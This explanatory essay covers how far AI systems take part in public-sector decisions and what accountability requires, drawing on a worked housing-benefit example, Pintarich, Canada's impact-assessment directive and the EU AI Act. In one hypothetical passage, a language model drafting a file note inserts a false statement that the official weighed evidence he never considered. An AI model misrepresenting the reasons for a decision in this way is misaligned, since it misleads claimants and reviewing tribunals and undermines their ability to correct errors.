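# Levels of AI involvement in decisions: analysis, recommendation, record preparation and delegated decisions

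## Four ways AI can take part in a decision, and what accountability requires

Public authorities, hospitals and the operators of aircraft and power plants use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions that affect other people. In government these include paying or refusing a benefit, issuing a licence, imposing a fine and choosing whom to inspect. The system's part in these decisions varies a good deal, and so does who can explain them to the people affected. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that administrative law in most democracies obliges authorities to give reasons for consequential decisions. An authority that uses AI therefore needs someone who can defend those reasons.

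Four levels of involvement cover most of the ground:

- Analysis: the system sorts, searches, scores or summarises information and proposes no outcome.
- Recommendation: the system proposes an outcome that a person may accept or reject.
- Record preparation: the system drafts the file note, case summary, statement of reasons or report on which a decision rests or which explains it.
- Delegated decision: the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case.

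### One housing-benefit claim at four levels

An invented claim shows how the four ways differ. Ms Lane applies to her council for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Under the council's scheme (also invented), a claimant does not qualify if her income averaged more than £1,500 a month over the last three months. Ms Lane's payslips show £1,300, £1,300 and £2,200, an average of £1,600. But £900 of the last payslip was back pay from the year before, and her employer has confirmed this in a letter. Without the back pay, her average is £1,300.

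The scheme lets the official leave out a one-off payment where counting it would misrepresent the claimant's income. The official therefore has discretion, which is authority to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the circumstances of the case. Mr Shah is the accountable official, meaning that he holds the legal authority for the decision and must answer for it. Whatever the level of AI involvement, suppose Ms Lane's claim fails and she asks, "Why was I refused?"

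At the level of analysis, Mr Shah opens the file and finds a one-page summary on top of the scanned documents. It lists the rent, the household and an average income of £1,600 against a limit of £1,500, but omits the employer's letter. It proposes no outcome. Mr Shah reads the summary, glances at the payslips and refuses the claim. He can tell Ms Lane himself that her income was over the limit and that he knew of no reason to leave any of it out. That answer is honest but incomplete, because he cannot tell her why the letter wasn't brought to his attention. Explaining that would require examining the summarising software, and even that might not be enough.

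With a recommendation, the screen also carries the line "Refuse: income above limit" and two buttons, one to accept the outcome and one to change it. The button for changing it gives Mr Shah an override, the power to replace the system's output with a different outcome. If he goes through the payslips and the letter and agrees with the proposal, he can still give Ms Lane a proper answer. Automation bias may prevent this. The term means the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong: the letter is in the file, Mr Shah has time to read it, and he accepts the refusal anyway. (Researchers have measured how far recommendations sway the people who receive them.)

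Nominal approval is a different failure, in which Mr Shah signs off without the time, information or authority to reach a different result. He may have ninety claims to close by the evening, no access to the letter, or a manager who blocks overrides. Automation bias concerns how a person judges the evidence, whereas nominal approval comes from how the employer has arranged the work, so training Mr Shah to be more sceptical will do little about it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, argue that overseers need the independence to question and challenge a system's output, and that adding a person to the process does not by itself settle who is accountable. Their framework is conceptual and does not test real overseers, but the logic on this point seems sound without a test, because a person who could not have refused a result cannot explain why he approved it.

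Record preparation can leave the choice of outcome entirely to Mr Shah. Suppose he works from the payslips alone, with no summary or recommendation, overlooks the employer's letter and types "refuse, over income". A language model then drafts the file note and the reply to Ms Lane. The draft reads well and includes the plausible but false statement that the council considered the letter and concluded that the £900 was part of her regular earnings. The letter is in the file, and Mr Shah signs. Ms Lane receives a fuller answer than he would have written himself, but it misstates why she was refused. If she asks for a review, in which another official, a tribunal or a court reconsiders the decision, the reviewer will probably take the note as evidence that Mr Shah weighed the back pay.

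In a delegated decision, Mr Shah sees at most a weekly count of refusals. Overnight, the software averages the payslips, compares the result with the limit and sends the letter. No official has decided Ms Lane's claim, but somebody decided to put the limit into the software and either chose to leave out the exception for one-off payments or never thought of it. If that was the head of the benefits service, she can tell Ms Lane which rule the council applies and which figure the software used, but not why the council counted the back pay in her case, because nobody considered whether it should.

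### The engineering scales

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers decades before public authorities bought language models. Aviation and nuclear regulators now have autonomy scales of their own, but the most widely cited list goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and especially of their mechanical arms and sensors. In the version that later writers usually reprint, its ten levels run as follows:

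| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human on request |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
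| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

Part of Ms Lane's case fits this list. A recommendation corresponds to level 4 or 5, and a delegated decision to level 7 or above. Level 6 is harder to place, because if Mr Shah has until midnight to stop a batch of refusals, whether he decides any of them depends on how many there are and what he can see of each. The list barely covers analysis, because it measures how far the computer goes in choosing and acting, and a summary can shape a choice without setting out any options. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

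In the same year, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separated four functions that a single list combines: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the council's office, the four functions would be collecting the payslips, working out the average, choosing to refuse the claim, and then closing it and notifying Ms Lane. The council could automate the collecting and the averaging almost completely and leave the choice to Mr Shah. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Mr Shah's job, for example, becomes checking a summary instead of reading a file.

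Neither scheme has a step for writing the reasons, which is understandable given the machines that engineers had in mind. One system under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s let an operator store commands for a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut from a bolt and drop it into a box. The operator could check whether the nut was in the box, and nobody was entitled to a statement of reasons. Where the ten levels have the computer inform anyone, it tells its operator what it has done. They do not provide for explaining why to a third person, such as Ms Lane, who wants to know.

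Record preparation needs its own level, even though the refusal letter could be grouped with closing the claim as part of carrying out the decision. Language models now draft statements of reasons, and these can misdescribe how somebody reached the decision even when the decision is correct and every other step has gone to plan.

### What accountability requires

In everyday political talk, "accountability" can mean openness, fairness, efficiency or good government in general. Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given official or agency was accountable at all, so he defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, who may be an official or an organisation, is obliged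 to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

This definition excludes transparency and participation, which often pass for accountability. A council that publishes the source code of its benefits software is transparent, but no particular forum is thereby obliged to examine the code. Consulting residents before buying the software lets them participate in the decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition and require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions"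 partly because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish, and partly because forums also approve and reward.

Software cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer consequences, so on this definition the actor must be a person or an organisation at every level of AI involvement, including delegated decisions. Finding the right one was difficult before AI. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which many people handle a decision and those who shaped it have often left by the time its faults appear. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for all, or judge individuals on what each of them contributed. Bovens thinks judging individuals is the most morally adequate way to assign blame. Holding the organisation liable has a practical advantage, because the forum does not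 have to work out who did what.

AI increases the number of people and organisations that contribute to a decision, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an open debate about whether it should fall on the official who relied on a system's output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. A tribunal hearing Ms Lane's case can largely avoid this question by directing its ruling at the council, but a disciplinary body judging Mr Shah has to know what he saw and what he was free to do.

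Dividing the definition into four parts that an outsider can check makes it easier to apply to actual cases. Bovens does not divide it this way, and the parts on real reasons and on correction go somewhat beyond his text.

1. An identifiable decider. Can the authority name the person or body that had the power to decide the case, or to let software decide it, and that used this power?
2. Reasons that were the real reasons. Did the considerations in the statement actually produce the outcome? Bovens requires explanation and justification, but he was not writing about explanations that a machine composes without access to anyone's deliberation.
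3. A means of correction. Can the person affected bring the case before someone with enough information and power to change the result? Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences for the actor. For Ms Lane it is the main thing she wants, so it deserves a separate check.
4. Consequences. Does anything follow for the decider or the authority if the account turns out to be bad? This could be a reprimand, a damages award, a critical report or the loss of the power to use the system.

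A case can satisfy some of these and fail others. When the language model drafts the reasons, Ms Lane can identify Mr Shah, a tribunal can reverse him and the council can discipline him, but the reasons are false. The false reasons also make correction less likely, because a tribunal that believes Mr Shah weighed the back pay has less cause to step in. When the software refuses the claim by itself, no official has considered it, but the stated reason, that £1,600 is more than £1,500, is the real one. A reviewer might well find the missing exception sooner from that letter than from Mr Shah's signed note. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the actor-and-forum approach, places accountability mostly after the event, beginning with the duty to give reasons. By then the forum depends heavily on the file, so an error in the record can affect every later stage.

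### Rule-based software, statistical scores and language models

Whether anyone can recover the real reasons also depends on the kind of system. In rule-based software, such as the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, people write the rules into the code. An expert can in principle trace a refusal to a particular rule, though thousands of interacting rules may prevent this. Those platforms typically failed because programmers had coded rules wrongly. A statistical score comes from a model that has learned from past cases which features tend to go with an outcome. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect the weight it gives each factor, but other scoring models are too complex for even experts to follow. A language model, generally trained by an outside company,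 has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can write about almost any subject. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on such models, wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

Language models make it harder to find the reasons for a decision. If rule-based software refuses a claim, an investigator can look up the rule. If a language model recommends refusal and Mr Shah asks it why, the model generates more text, which Rystrøm and colleagues warn may not reflect the actual basis for the recommendation. They add that the text's persuasive tone may increase automation bias.

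They also object to classifying systems only by their role in a decision, since a system that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of argument. The objection applies to the four levels too. A finding about recommendations means little without knowing what kind of system made them, and researchers often do not say. Rystrøm and colleagues examined a sample of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and found that many did not specify the system or drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

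### Why the levels are not a ladder

In casework, people can have more control at a higher level of AI involvement than at a lower one, so the four levels don't rank decisions by how much control people keep. Critics of the ten-level engineering scale have made a similar point, objecting that the scale implies any increase in automation must reduce human control.

Instead of the summary that omits the employer's letter, the AI could have given Mr Shah a tentative recommendation: "Refuse, low confidence. Employer's letter mentions £900 back pay; check whether to exclude." This is nominally a greater level of involvement, since it proposes an outcome, but it also shows him the decisive fact and leaves him better placed to use his discretion. The summary gives him no proposal to override and doesn't show him the question he ought to have considered. He can reject a recommendation just by disagreeing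 with it, but to reject a summary he must first suspect that something is missing and then do the reading that the summary was supposed to save him.

A single product can also work at several levels on the same claim. An assistant inside the council's case-management software might summarise the documents, propose an outcome, draft the letter and pay the simplest claims without referring them to anyone. Anyone assessing the product therefore has to identify the level for each decision, and sometimes for each step. The levels also affect one another. If a finished refusal letter is waiting when Mr Shah opens the file, he can agree with one click but has to write a new letter if he disagrees, so the draft works as a recommendation whatever the council calls it.

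Agentic systems, typically language models that carry out a series of actions with other software, make the steps even harder to separate. Such a system might ask Ms Lane for another payslip, wait fourteen days and close her claim if no reply arrives. Each action looks clerical, but closing the claim leaves her without the benefit, just as a refusal would. Rystrøm and colleagues consider government use of these systems to be in its infancy. They expect responsibility to become harder to attach to individual officials as it shifts from single decisions to a continuing process.

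The council can change the level of AI involvement without changing the software. If it doubles Mr Shah's caseload, he may no longer have time to check recommendations he used to examine properly. His approval then becomes a formality, and the refusal Ms Lane receives is in effect a delegated decision, although the file still names Mr Shah as the decision-maker.

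## The view that a person must make decisions that call for judgement

Ms Lane's entitlement to housing benefit depends on whether the council counts £900 of back pay, and the scheme has no formula for deciding that. Someone has to read the employer's letter, consider the purpose of the income limit, and choose. Many public lawyers and campaigners hold that a person must make the decision when the law leaves a choice like this open, even if software does the arithmetic well. They don't necessarily object to all automation. One constituent told Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, that automation was fine where entitlement rests on inflexible criteria, but that they were "totally against" AI as the sole decision-maker wherever there is room for discretion.

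### Why judgement should need a person

Legislatures create discretion when they cannot foresee every case or do not want one answer for all of them. Ms Lane's scheme lets an official choose which payments to leave out, rather than listing them. The official has to look at her circumstances and be prepared to depart from the usual answer. Software that applies fixed criteria settles her case before anyone has looked at it. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and it can make a decision unlawful even when the result is reasonable. The Public Law Project (PLP), a British legal charity, argued in a briefing to the UK Parliament that automated technologies cannot supply discretion or professional judgement, because they apply set rules or conduct statistical analysis.

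This view looks weaker than it once did if it is a claim about what machines can do. A language model with access to Ms Lane's file could find the employer's letter and write a page on whether to exclude the £900. The reasons on that page might not be the real ones, but the same is true of the reasons an official writes. Anyone who bases this view entirely on the limits of current software will have to keep revising it as software improves.

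This is less of a problem for the argument from the right to be heard. Part of that argument is about accuracy, since a decision-maker who listens to Ms Lane explain the back pay is less likely to get her case wrong. But people who hold the view think she would be entitled to a hearing even if it never changed a result. The council is about to withhold money she needs for rent, so in their view she should be able to put her case to someone who understands what a refusal would mean for her and whom she could persuade. Software may produce a different output when she supplies a different document, but on this view she hasn't persuaded anyone. An official with no power to depart from the output can't give her that kind of hearing either, so the argument rules out nominal approval as well as full automation.

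*Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* (Jančát, 2025) describes how Austria limits the right to a hearing. An authority may decide without an oral hearing if the documents establish the facts and the applicant gets everything requested, as with some study grants. A driver caught by a traffic camera may receive a penalty without a chance to comment. The driver can then appeal without giving grounds, which cancels the penalty and starts ordinary proceedings. The traffic procedure suggests that a hearing can come after an automated decision if reaching a person is easy and the delay does little harm. Ms Lane may not be able to wait for a later hearing because she has rent to pay.

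A third argument concerns authority. A statute usually gives a power to a particular office-holder, who may not hand it to someone else unless the law allows it. If Mr Shah needs permission to pass Ms Lane's claim to another department, he surely needs it to pass the claim to a contractor's software. Jančát reports that Austria's Constitutional Court has similarly required, since the 1980s, that the authority responsible for a decision be able to exercise decisive influence over the computer-supported process that produces it. A fully automated decision is therefore unlawful in Austria unless a special statute permits it, as one does for annual income tax adjustments. This argument is the easiest for a government to meet because it requires only permission, which a parliament can grant for a discretionary decision as readily as for a calculation.

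Blame is harder to pass on, because software can't bear it. But a person or an organisation remains accountable even for a delegated decision, so this alone is no argument against automation. Supporters of the view also claim that whoever takes the blame should have weighed the case. If Mr Shah wrongly counts the back pay, a tribunal can ask him for his reasons and his superiors can criticise his judgement. If software wrongly counts it, the head of the service can be criticised for how she set it up. That may be a serious fault, but no one can answer for the judgement that Ms Lane's circumstances were insufficient, because no one considered them.

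### How the law turns the view into a rule

Germany has the plainest rule. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning latitude in judging whether a case meets an open-ended standard. Even with such a provision, the section would not allow an automated refusal of Ms Lane's claim, because the official has discretion over the £900, although a more specific statute could override it. Under section 24, an authority that uses automatic systems to issue decisions must also take account of relevant facts that the person puts forward and the automated process would miss, such as the employer's letter in Ms Lane's case.

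Section 35a does not apply to a decision that an official approves with a click. Under Austria's rule, courts accept an automatically produced decision if an authorised person approves sending it. Neither rule ensures that the person has examined the case.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, allow an authority to split a case between a person and a system. The authority may decide a matter automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do. Mr Shah could decide what to do about the back pay and leave the averaging and the letter to software. This seems to suit casework better, because a case often needs one judgement and a dozen calculations. But it depends heavily on the advance judgement, because whoever designs the sorting has to foresee that some claims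 will come with an employer's letter.

For now, Australia authorises automated decisions statute by statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the federal drafting office, tells officials in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (updated March 2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The office distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those involving judgement, such as whether to start an investigation, whether someone is a fit and proper person, or whether someone has made reasonable efforts. It does not rule out automating the second group, but an agency that wants to do so should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and can expect Senate committees to ask whether the system would apply predetermined criteria inflexibly to decisions that should be made on their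 individual merits. The office describes the note as a starting point and says that it is neither official policy nor a comprehensive statement of the law.

According to the same guidance, the legislation must nominate a natural person, by position or title, as having ultimate responsibility, typically by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The usual nominees are the minister or the head of the agency, although the office also lists the legal entity itself, which is not a natural person. None of them will have read Ms Lane's file. Nomination deals with the problem of authority and gives a court someone to address, but it abandons the idea that the person who takes the blame should have weighed the case. Under an earlier version, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), legislation was also expected to let the person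 who arranges for a system replace its decision with a better one. The March text leaves such safeguards to advice from the Attorney-General's Department.

The Australian requirement of express authority applies to systems that make decisions. Slovakia's Constitutional Court has applied a similar requirement to analysis. According to Jančát, the court held in 2021 that automated assessments of a business's tax risk needed a legal basis whether they led to a decision or to inaction.

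### Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation

All these rules assume that one can tell whether a person has made a decision. An Australian tax case shows how much can depend on this. It involved a program that produced template letters, not AI.

According to Woellner (2020), in *‘It is a bad look’*, the Australian Taxation Office assessed Mr Pintarich as owing about A$1.1 million, including some A$300,000 in general interest charge, the interest that builds up on unpaid tax. He asked the office to waive all the interest and agree to a payment arrangement. In December 2014 an officer keyed details into a program, which generated a letter under the Deputy Commissioner's signature block. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum by 30 January 2015. Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions* reports that Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, which relied on it in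 lending him money, and that he paid on the agreed date.

The tax office maintained that the lump sum covered only the tax and that it had yet to consider the interest. In May 2016 it waived part of the interest. Mr Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office no longer had the power to make that decision because the 2014 letter had already waived the whole charge.

Mr Pintarich lost before a single judge in 2017. HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a decision is not a decision* sets out the finding that mattered most later, that the officer had not deliberated on the request to waive the interest when the letter went out. He did not challenge this finding on appeal. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia heard the appeal in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), and Justices Moshinsky and Derrington formed the majority against him.

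According to Primerus, a network of law firms, the majority agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would discharge both the tax and the interest. But they held that a valid decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces this test to an earlier immigration case. The letter looked like an objective manifestation, but nobody had gone through the process of deciding to waive the interest. There was therefore no decision in 2014, and the office was free to make one in 2016.

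Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that an authority that sends someone what appears to be a decision should not be able to disown it because the letter does not match what an official had in mind, as this would undermine basic principles of administrative law. He also thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to change with the way authorities work, since technology now lets them make all or part of a decision without human thought.

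The ruling left Mr Pintarich with a further bill for interest, as well as the loan he had taken out relying on the letter. *Taxpayer loses out to ATO in 'awkward' court case* (Lian, 2018) reported that the High Court had refused him leave to appeal and that he was liable for the entire interest charge. But *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2017) describes the 2016 decision as a partial remission, so he presumably owed the remainder.

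A senior tax official called the office's refusal to waive the interest "a bad look". Responding to the ruling, the office said it had considered his requests three times and concluded each time that full remission was not warranted. But it accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them. Sladen Legal reports that the office also disclosed it had used the same template 82,217 times. Lian, in *‘Fulsome survey of facts and evidence’ required*, adds that it moved to remove unclear language from its template letters.

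The case is awkward for the view that judgement needs a person. A requirement of human thought should protect people from being powerless against a machine, but here it let an authority avoid being bound by its own letter. If Ms Lane's council sent her an automatic letter granting her claim, it could try the same argument after she had signed a lease. If the letter refused her claim, a court might find that there was no decision for her to challenge.

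Supporters of the view can reply that it does not depend on the majority's conclusion. The law could require a person to decide before an authority refuses someone and still hold the authority to a favourable letter that it sends by mistake. They might add that the trouble began when an official let a program state an outcome that nobody had considered. This seems right, but it makes human judgement a duty that the authority owes to the person affected, rather than part of the definition of a decision. Legislation of the kind the Australian drafting office describes avoids the problem of definition by attributing the system's decision to a named person, although that person still has not thought about the case.

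### The September 2026 bill

Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill in Australia's House of Representatives on 7 September 2026. She presented it as a response to Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that a royal commission found unlawful in 2023. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on an independent parliament-tracking site, the bill would prevent federal bodies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, without authorising any itself. Agencies would also have to assess risks before automating, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and make human override possible for high-risk uses.

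The bar on automating discretion is somewhat uncertain, because OPAX labels its summary as machine-written and warns that such summaries can contain errors. Kate Chaney's own announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), does not mention a bar. It promises mandatory oversight and override for high-risk decisions, which is a weaker protection because software could still exercise the discretion as long as a person could step in. Her speech to the House is closer to the summary. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she accepted that automation can process routine, rules-based decisions faster and more consistently, freeing public servants for complex cases where judgement and empathy matter most.

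OPAX listed the bill as before parliament on the day Chaney introduced it. Its prospects look poor. It is a private member's bill, not a government one. Of the five other Chaney bills that OPAX lists, one is still pending and four have come off the Notice Paper, the House's list of pending business. The government is planning its own framework under the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

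### Officials are inconsistent and biased too

When officials have discretion, two of them can read the same employer's letter and reach different answers, and one may more readily believe a claimant who reminds him of himself. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, part of a Senate committee report, lists accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automated decision-making. If software treated like cases alike and people did not, insisting that people decide would look like a preference for unfair decisions.

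People who hold this view can accept that officials are flawed but argue that a fault in software can affect every claimant, while Mr Shah's prejudices affect only his own caseload. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel includes bias and large numbers of inaccurate decisions in a short time among the risks of automation. Consistency is also only worth having when the cases are alike in the ways that matter. Software that always counts back pay is consistent, but it gives the wrong result for everyone whose back pay should be left out.

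This reply is only partly convincing. An agency can run software on thousands of old claims and measure its bias, while a prejudiced official may go unnoticed for years because every file contains a plausible reason. Whether people or software do better on a particular benefit has to be measured, and supporters of the view would be unwise to rest their whole case on the result. The right to be heard is a stronger argument for them because it does not depend on officials being more accurate. Even if officials make the decisions, an agency could use software to look for patterns in them.

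### The line between rules and discretion is unclear

The other objection is that the law requires officials to separate applying a rule from using discretion, when the two overlap. Before Mr Shah can use his discretion to leave out a one-off payment, he has to decide whether £900 of late wages is a one-off payment. Formally he is applying a rule, but doing so calls for judgement. Conversely, if every official in the council always leaves out back pay, they are in effect following a rule, even though each decision is formally discretionary.

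Authorities can also reduce how much judgement a decision calls for. In the 2025 version of its guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel suggested that an agency automating such decisions might need procedures setting out when the usual decision-maker would always, or never, be satisfied of something. These procedures make a discretion easier to program but may also fetter it, which the same guidance warns against. Parliaments can go further. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) called it a radical change when an Australian disability bill both narrowed the circumstances that count and allowed discretionary decisions to be automated.

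A fair reply is that the law works with unclear lines all the time, and that doubtful cases can go to a person. This gives officials more cases and reduces the savings from automation. The doubtful cases must also be identified, which is hard to do from the figures alone. Ms Lane's three payslip totals look ordinary, and only her employer's letter shows that her claim is unusual. A system that never reads the letter will put her claim with the routine refusals. Letting claimants ask for a person before a refusal takes effect would catch some of these cases, but only when claimants know what to ask.

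## The view that the risk of a decision should set how far AI may go

Human attention is scarce, so on this view it should go where an error would be serious, hard to reverse or hard to detect. Software can handle routine cases, with safeguards in proportion to the risk. Canada and the European Union have both written rules along these lines. Suppose Ms Lane's council receives 1,000 claims a week and its officials have 200 hours to spend on them. Each claim gets twelve minutes if a person must decide them all. If software can safely settle 800, officials can spend an hour on each of the other 200, which makes them much more likely to read the employer's letter.

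The risk-based view divides decisions differently from the view that judgement needs a person. Giving a claimant two extra days to send in a payslip takes discretion, but a system that granted every such request would do little harm. Stopping a family's benefit because their income has passed a fixed limit may involve no discretion, but the family could lose their home if the income figure were wrong. A rule based on judgement would have a person decide on the payslip extension and let software stop the benefit, while a rule based on risk would do roughly the opposite.

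Reversibility and detection matter because they affect whether anyone can correct an error. If the council wrongly refuses Ms Lane, it can pay her arrears, but it can't undo an eviction. She knows about the refusal and can complain, whereas a claimant whom the software underpays by £5 a week may never find out, so a council that waits for complaints will miss the error.

Supporters can point out that administrative law already adjusts procedure to the stakes, since someone facing deportation can expect a fuller hearing than someone applying for a parking permit. They also argue that if the law makes officials approve everything, overloaded officials will review serious cases as briefly as trivial ones, and approval will become nominal even for the decisions that most need a person.

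### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has applied the idea to its federal departments since April 2019, through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, including rule-based software and statistical models. A department therefore cannot avoid it by having an official sign the final decision. Software that only recommended refusing Ms Lane would be covered, and software that summarised her file probably would be too, because Mr Shah relies on the summary to assess her claim. The decisions at stake include whether immigrants or refugees can legally work and whether people must separate from their spouses or children, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

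Before putting a system into use, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, sets the level. A system scoring up to 25% is at Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

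Each level brings its own requirements. In the text in force in April 2024, the main ones were as follows:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none; reversible and brief | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | Very high; irreversible and perpetual |
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
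| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

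Departments must also explain more as the level rises. At the lowest level, a department must publish only a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must give the client a plain-language explanation whenever it refuses a benefit or service. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting the department's lawyers, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

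The directive has since changed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and the current directive has additional provisions and new numbering. The Secretariat confirms in its 2026 guidance that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

### Scoring Ms Lane's benefit

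Suppose a Canadian federal department ran Ms Lane's scheme and wanted a statistical model, trained on past claims, to grant or refuse new ones. The official guidance gives the maximum score for each area but not the weight of each question, so the scores in the last column below are invented. They are based on a system that uses a lot of personal data, serves people on low incomes, and makes decisions that a review can usually reverse.

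| Area | Questions | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 94 |

A score of 94 is about 56% of the maximum, which is Level III, so under the 2024 requirements a person must make the final decision. Suppose the department consults claimants' groups, tests its data for bias, keeps an audit trail and sets up a route for challenges, and so earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points. The 15% deduction lowers the score to just under 80, or 47% of the maximum. That is Level II, so the model may refuse Ms Lane's claim without anyone looking at it. The same deduction moves any risk score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

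There is a case for the deduction, because a well-tested system with a good route for challenges is less dangerous than a carelessly built one, and departments benefit from making the effort. But the official who might have read the employer's letter is no longer involved, and an audit trail doesn't replace him. If a department later adopts safeguards because its level requires them, they don't lower the level unless the department completes a new assessment.

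The exercise also shows a limit of scoring a whole system rather than each case, because the department has to choose one level for claimants whom the same error would harm to different degrees. For a claimant with savings, a wrong refusal is an inconvenience that back payments will mostly make up for, which fits Level II. For a claimant about to lose her home, the same refusal fits Level III or even IV.

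### What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what their providers intend them for. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight fields, including employment, policing, migration, justice and essential public benefits. Systems intended for these uses count as high-risk and remain legal, but their providers and deployers have to meet extra requirements.

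The Act covers less software than the Canadian directive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that not every automated decision-making system counts as AI under the Act, which requires an AI system to infer how to produce its output. The simple program that averages Ms Lane's payslips overnight and refuses her may therefore fall outside the Act.

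For a system that does count, adding a person does not lower the risk category. The European Commission treats human involvement as a duty that follows from high-risk status, and it explains that a provider cannot escape that status just by requiring a person to take part. What can take a system out of the category is Article 6(3), which exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions:

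- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of human work that is already complete;
- it detects decision-making patterns, or departures from earlier ones, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

Most of the exempt work is analysis. Procedural tasks include turning scanned documents into structured data, sorting incoming papers and finding duplicates. Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and showing Mr Shah the legal provisions that apply. Software that detects departures from past patterns, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, also does analysis, but of finished decisions. The European Commission reads all the exemption conditions narrowly. For instance, a system may file visa documents into fixed folders, but may not hide any or label some as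 less useful. The one-page summary of Ms Lane's file would probably not count as preparatory on this reading, because it compares her income with the limit and so evaluates her particular case.

Record preparation qualifies only when a person has already done the work. Software could clarify reasons Mr Shah had written, or link his conclusions to the evidence in the file. According to the Commission, an improvement should not change the rights, protection or legal or economic position of the person affected. The false sentence that a language model added to Mr Shah's file note weakened Ms Lane's position on review, so it seems to go beyond improvement. A provider could still argue that Mr Shah had finished deciding and the software only wrote up the result.

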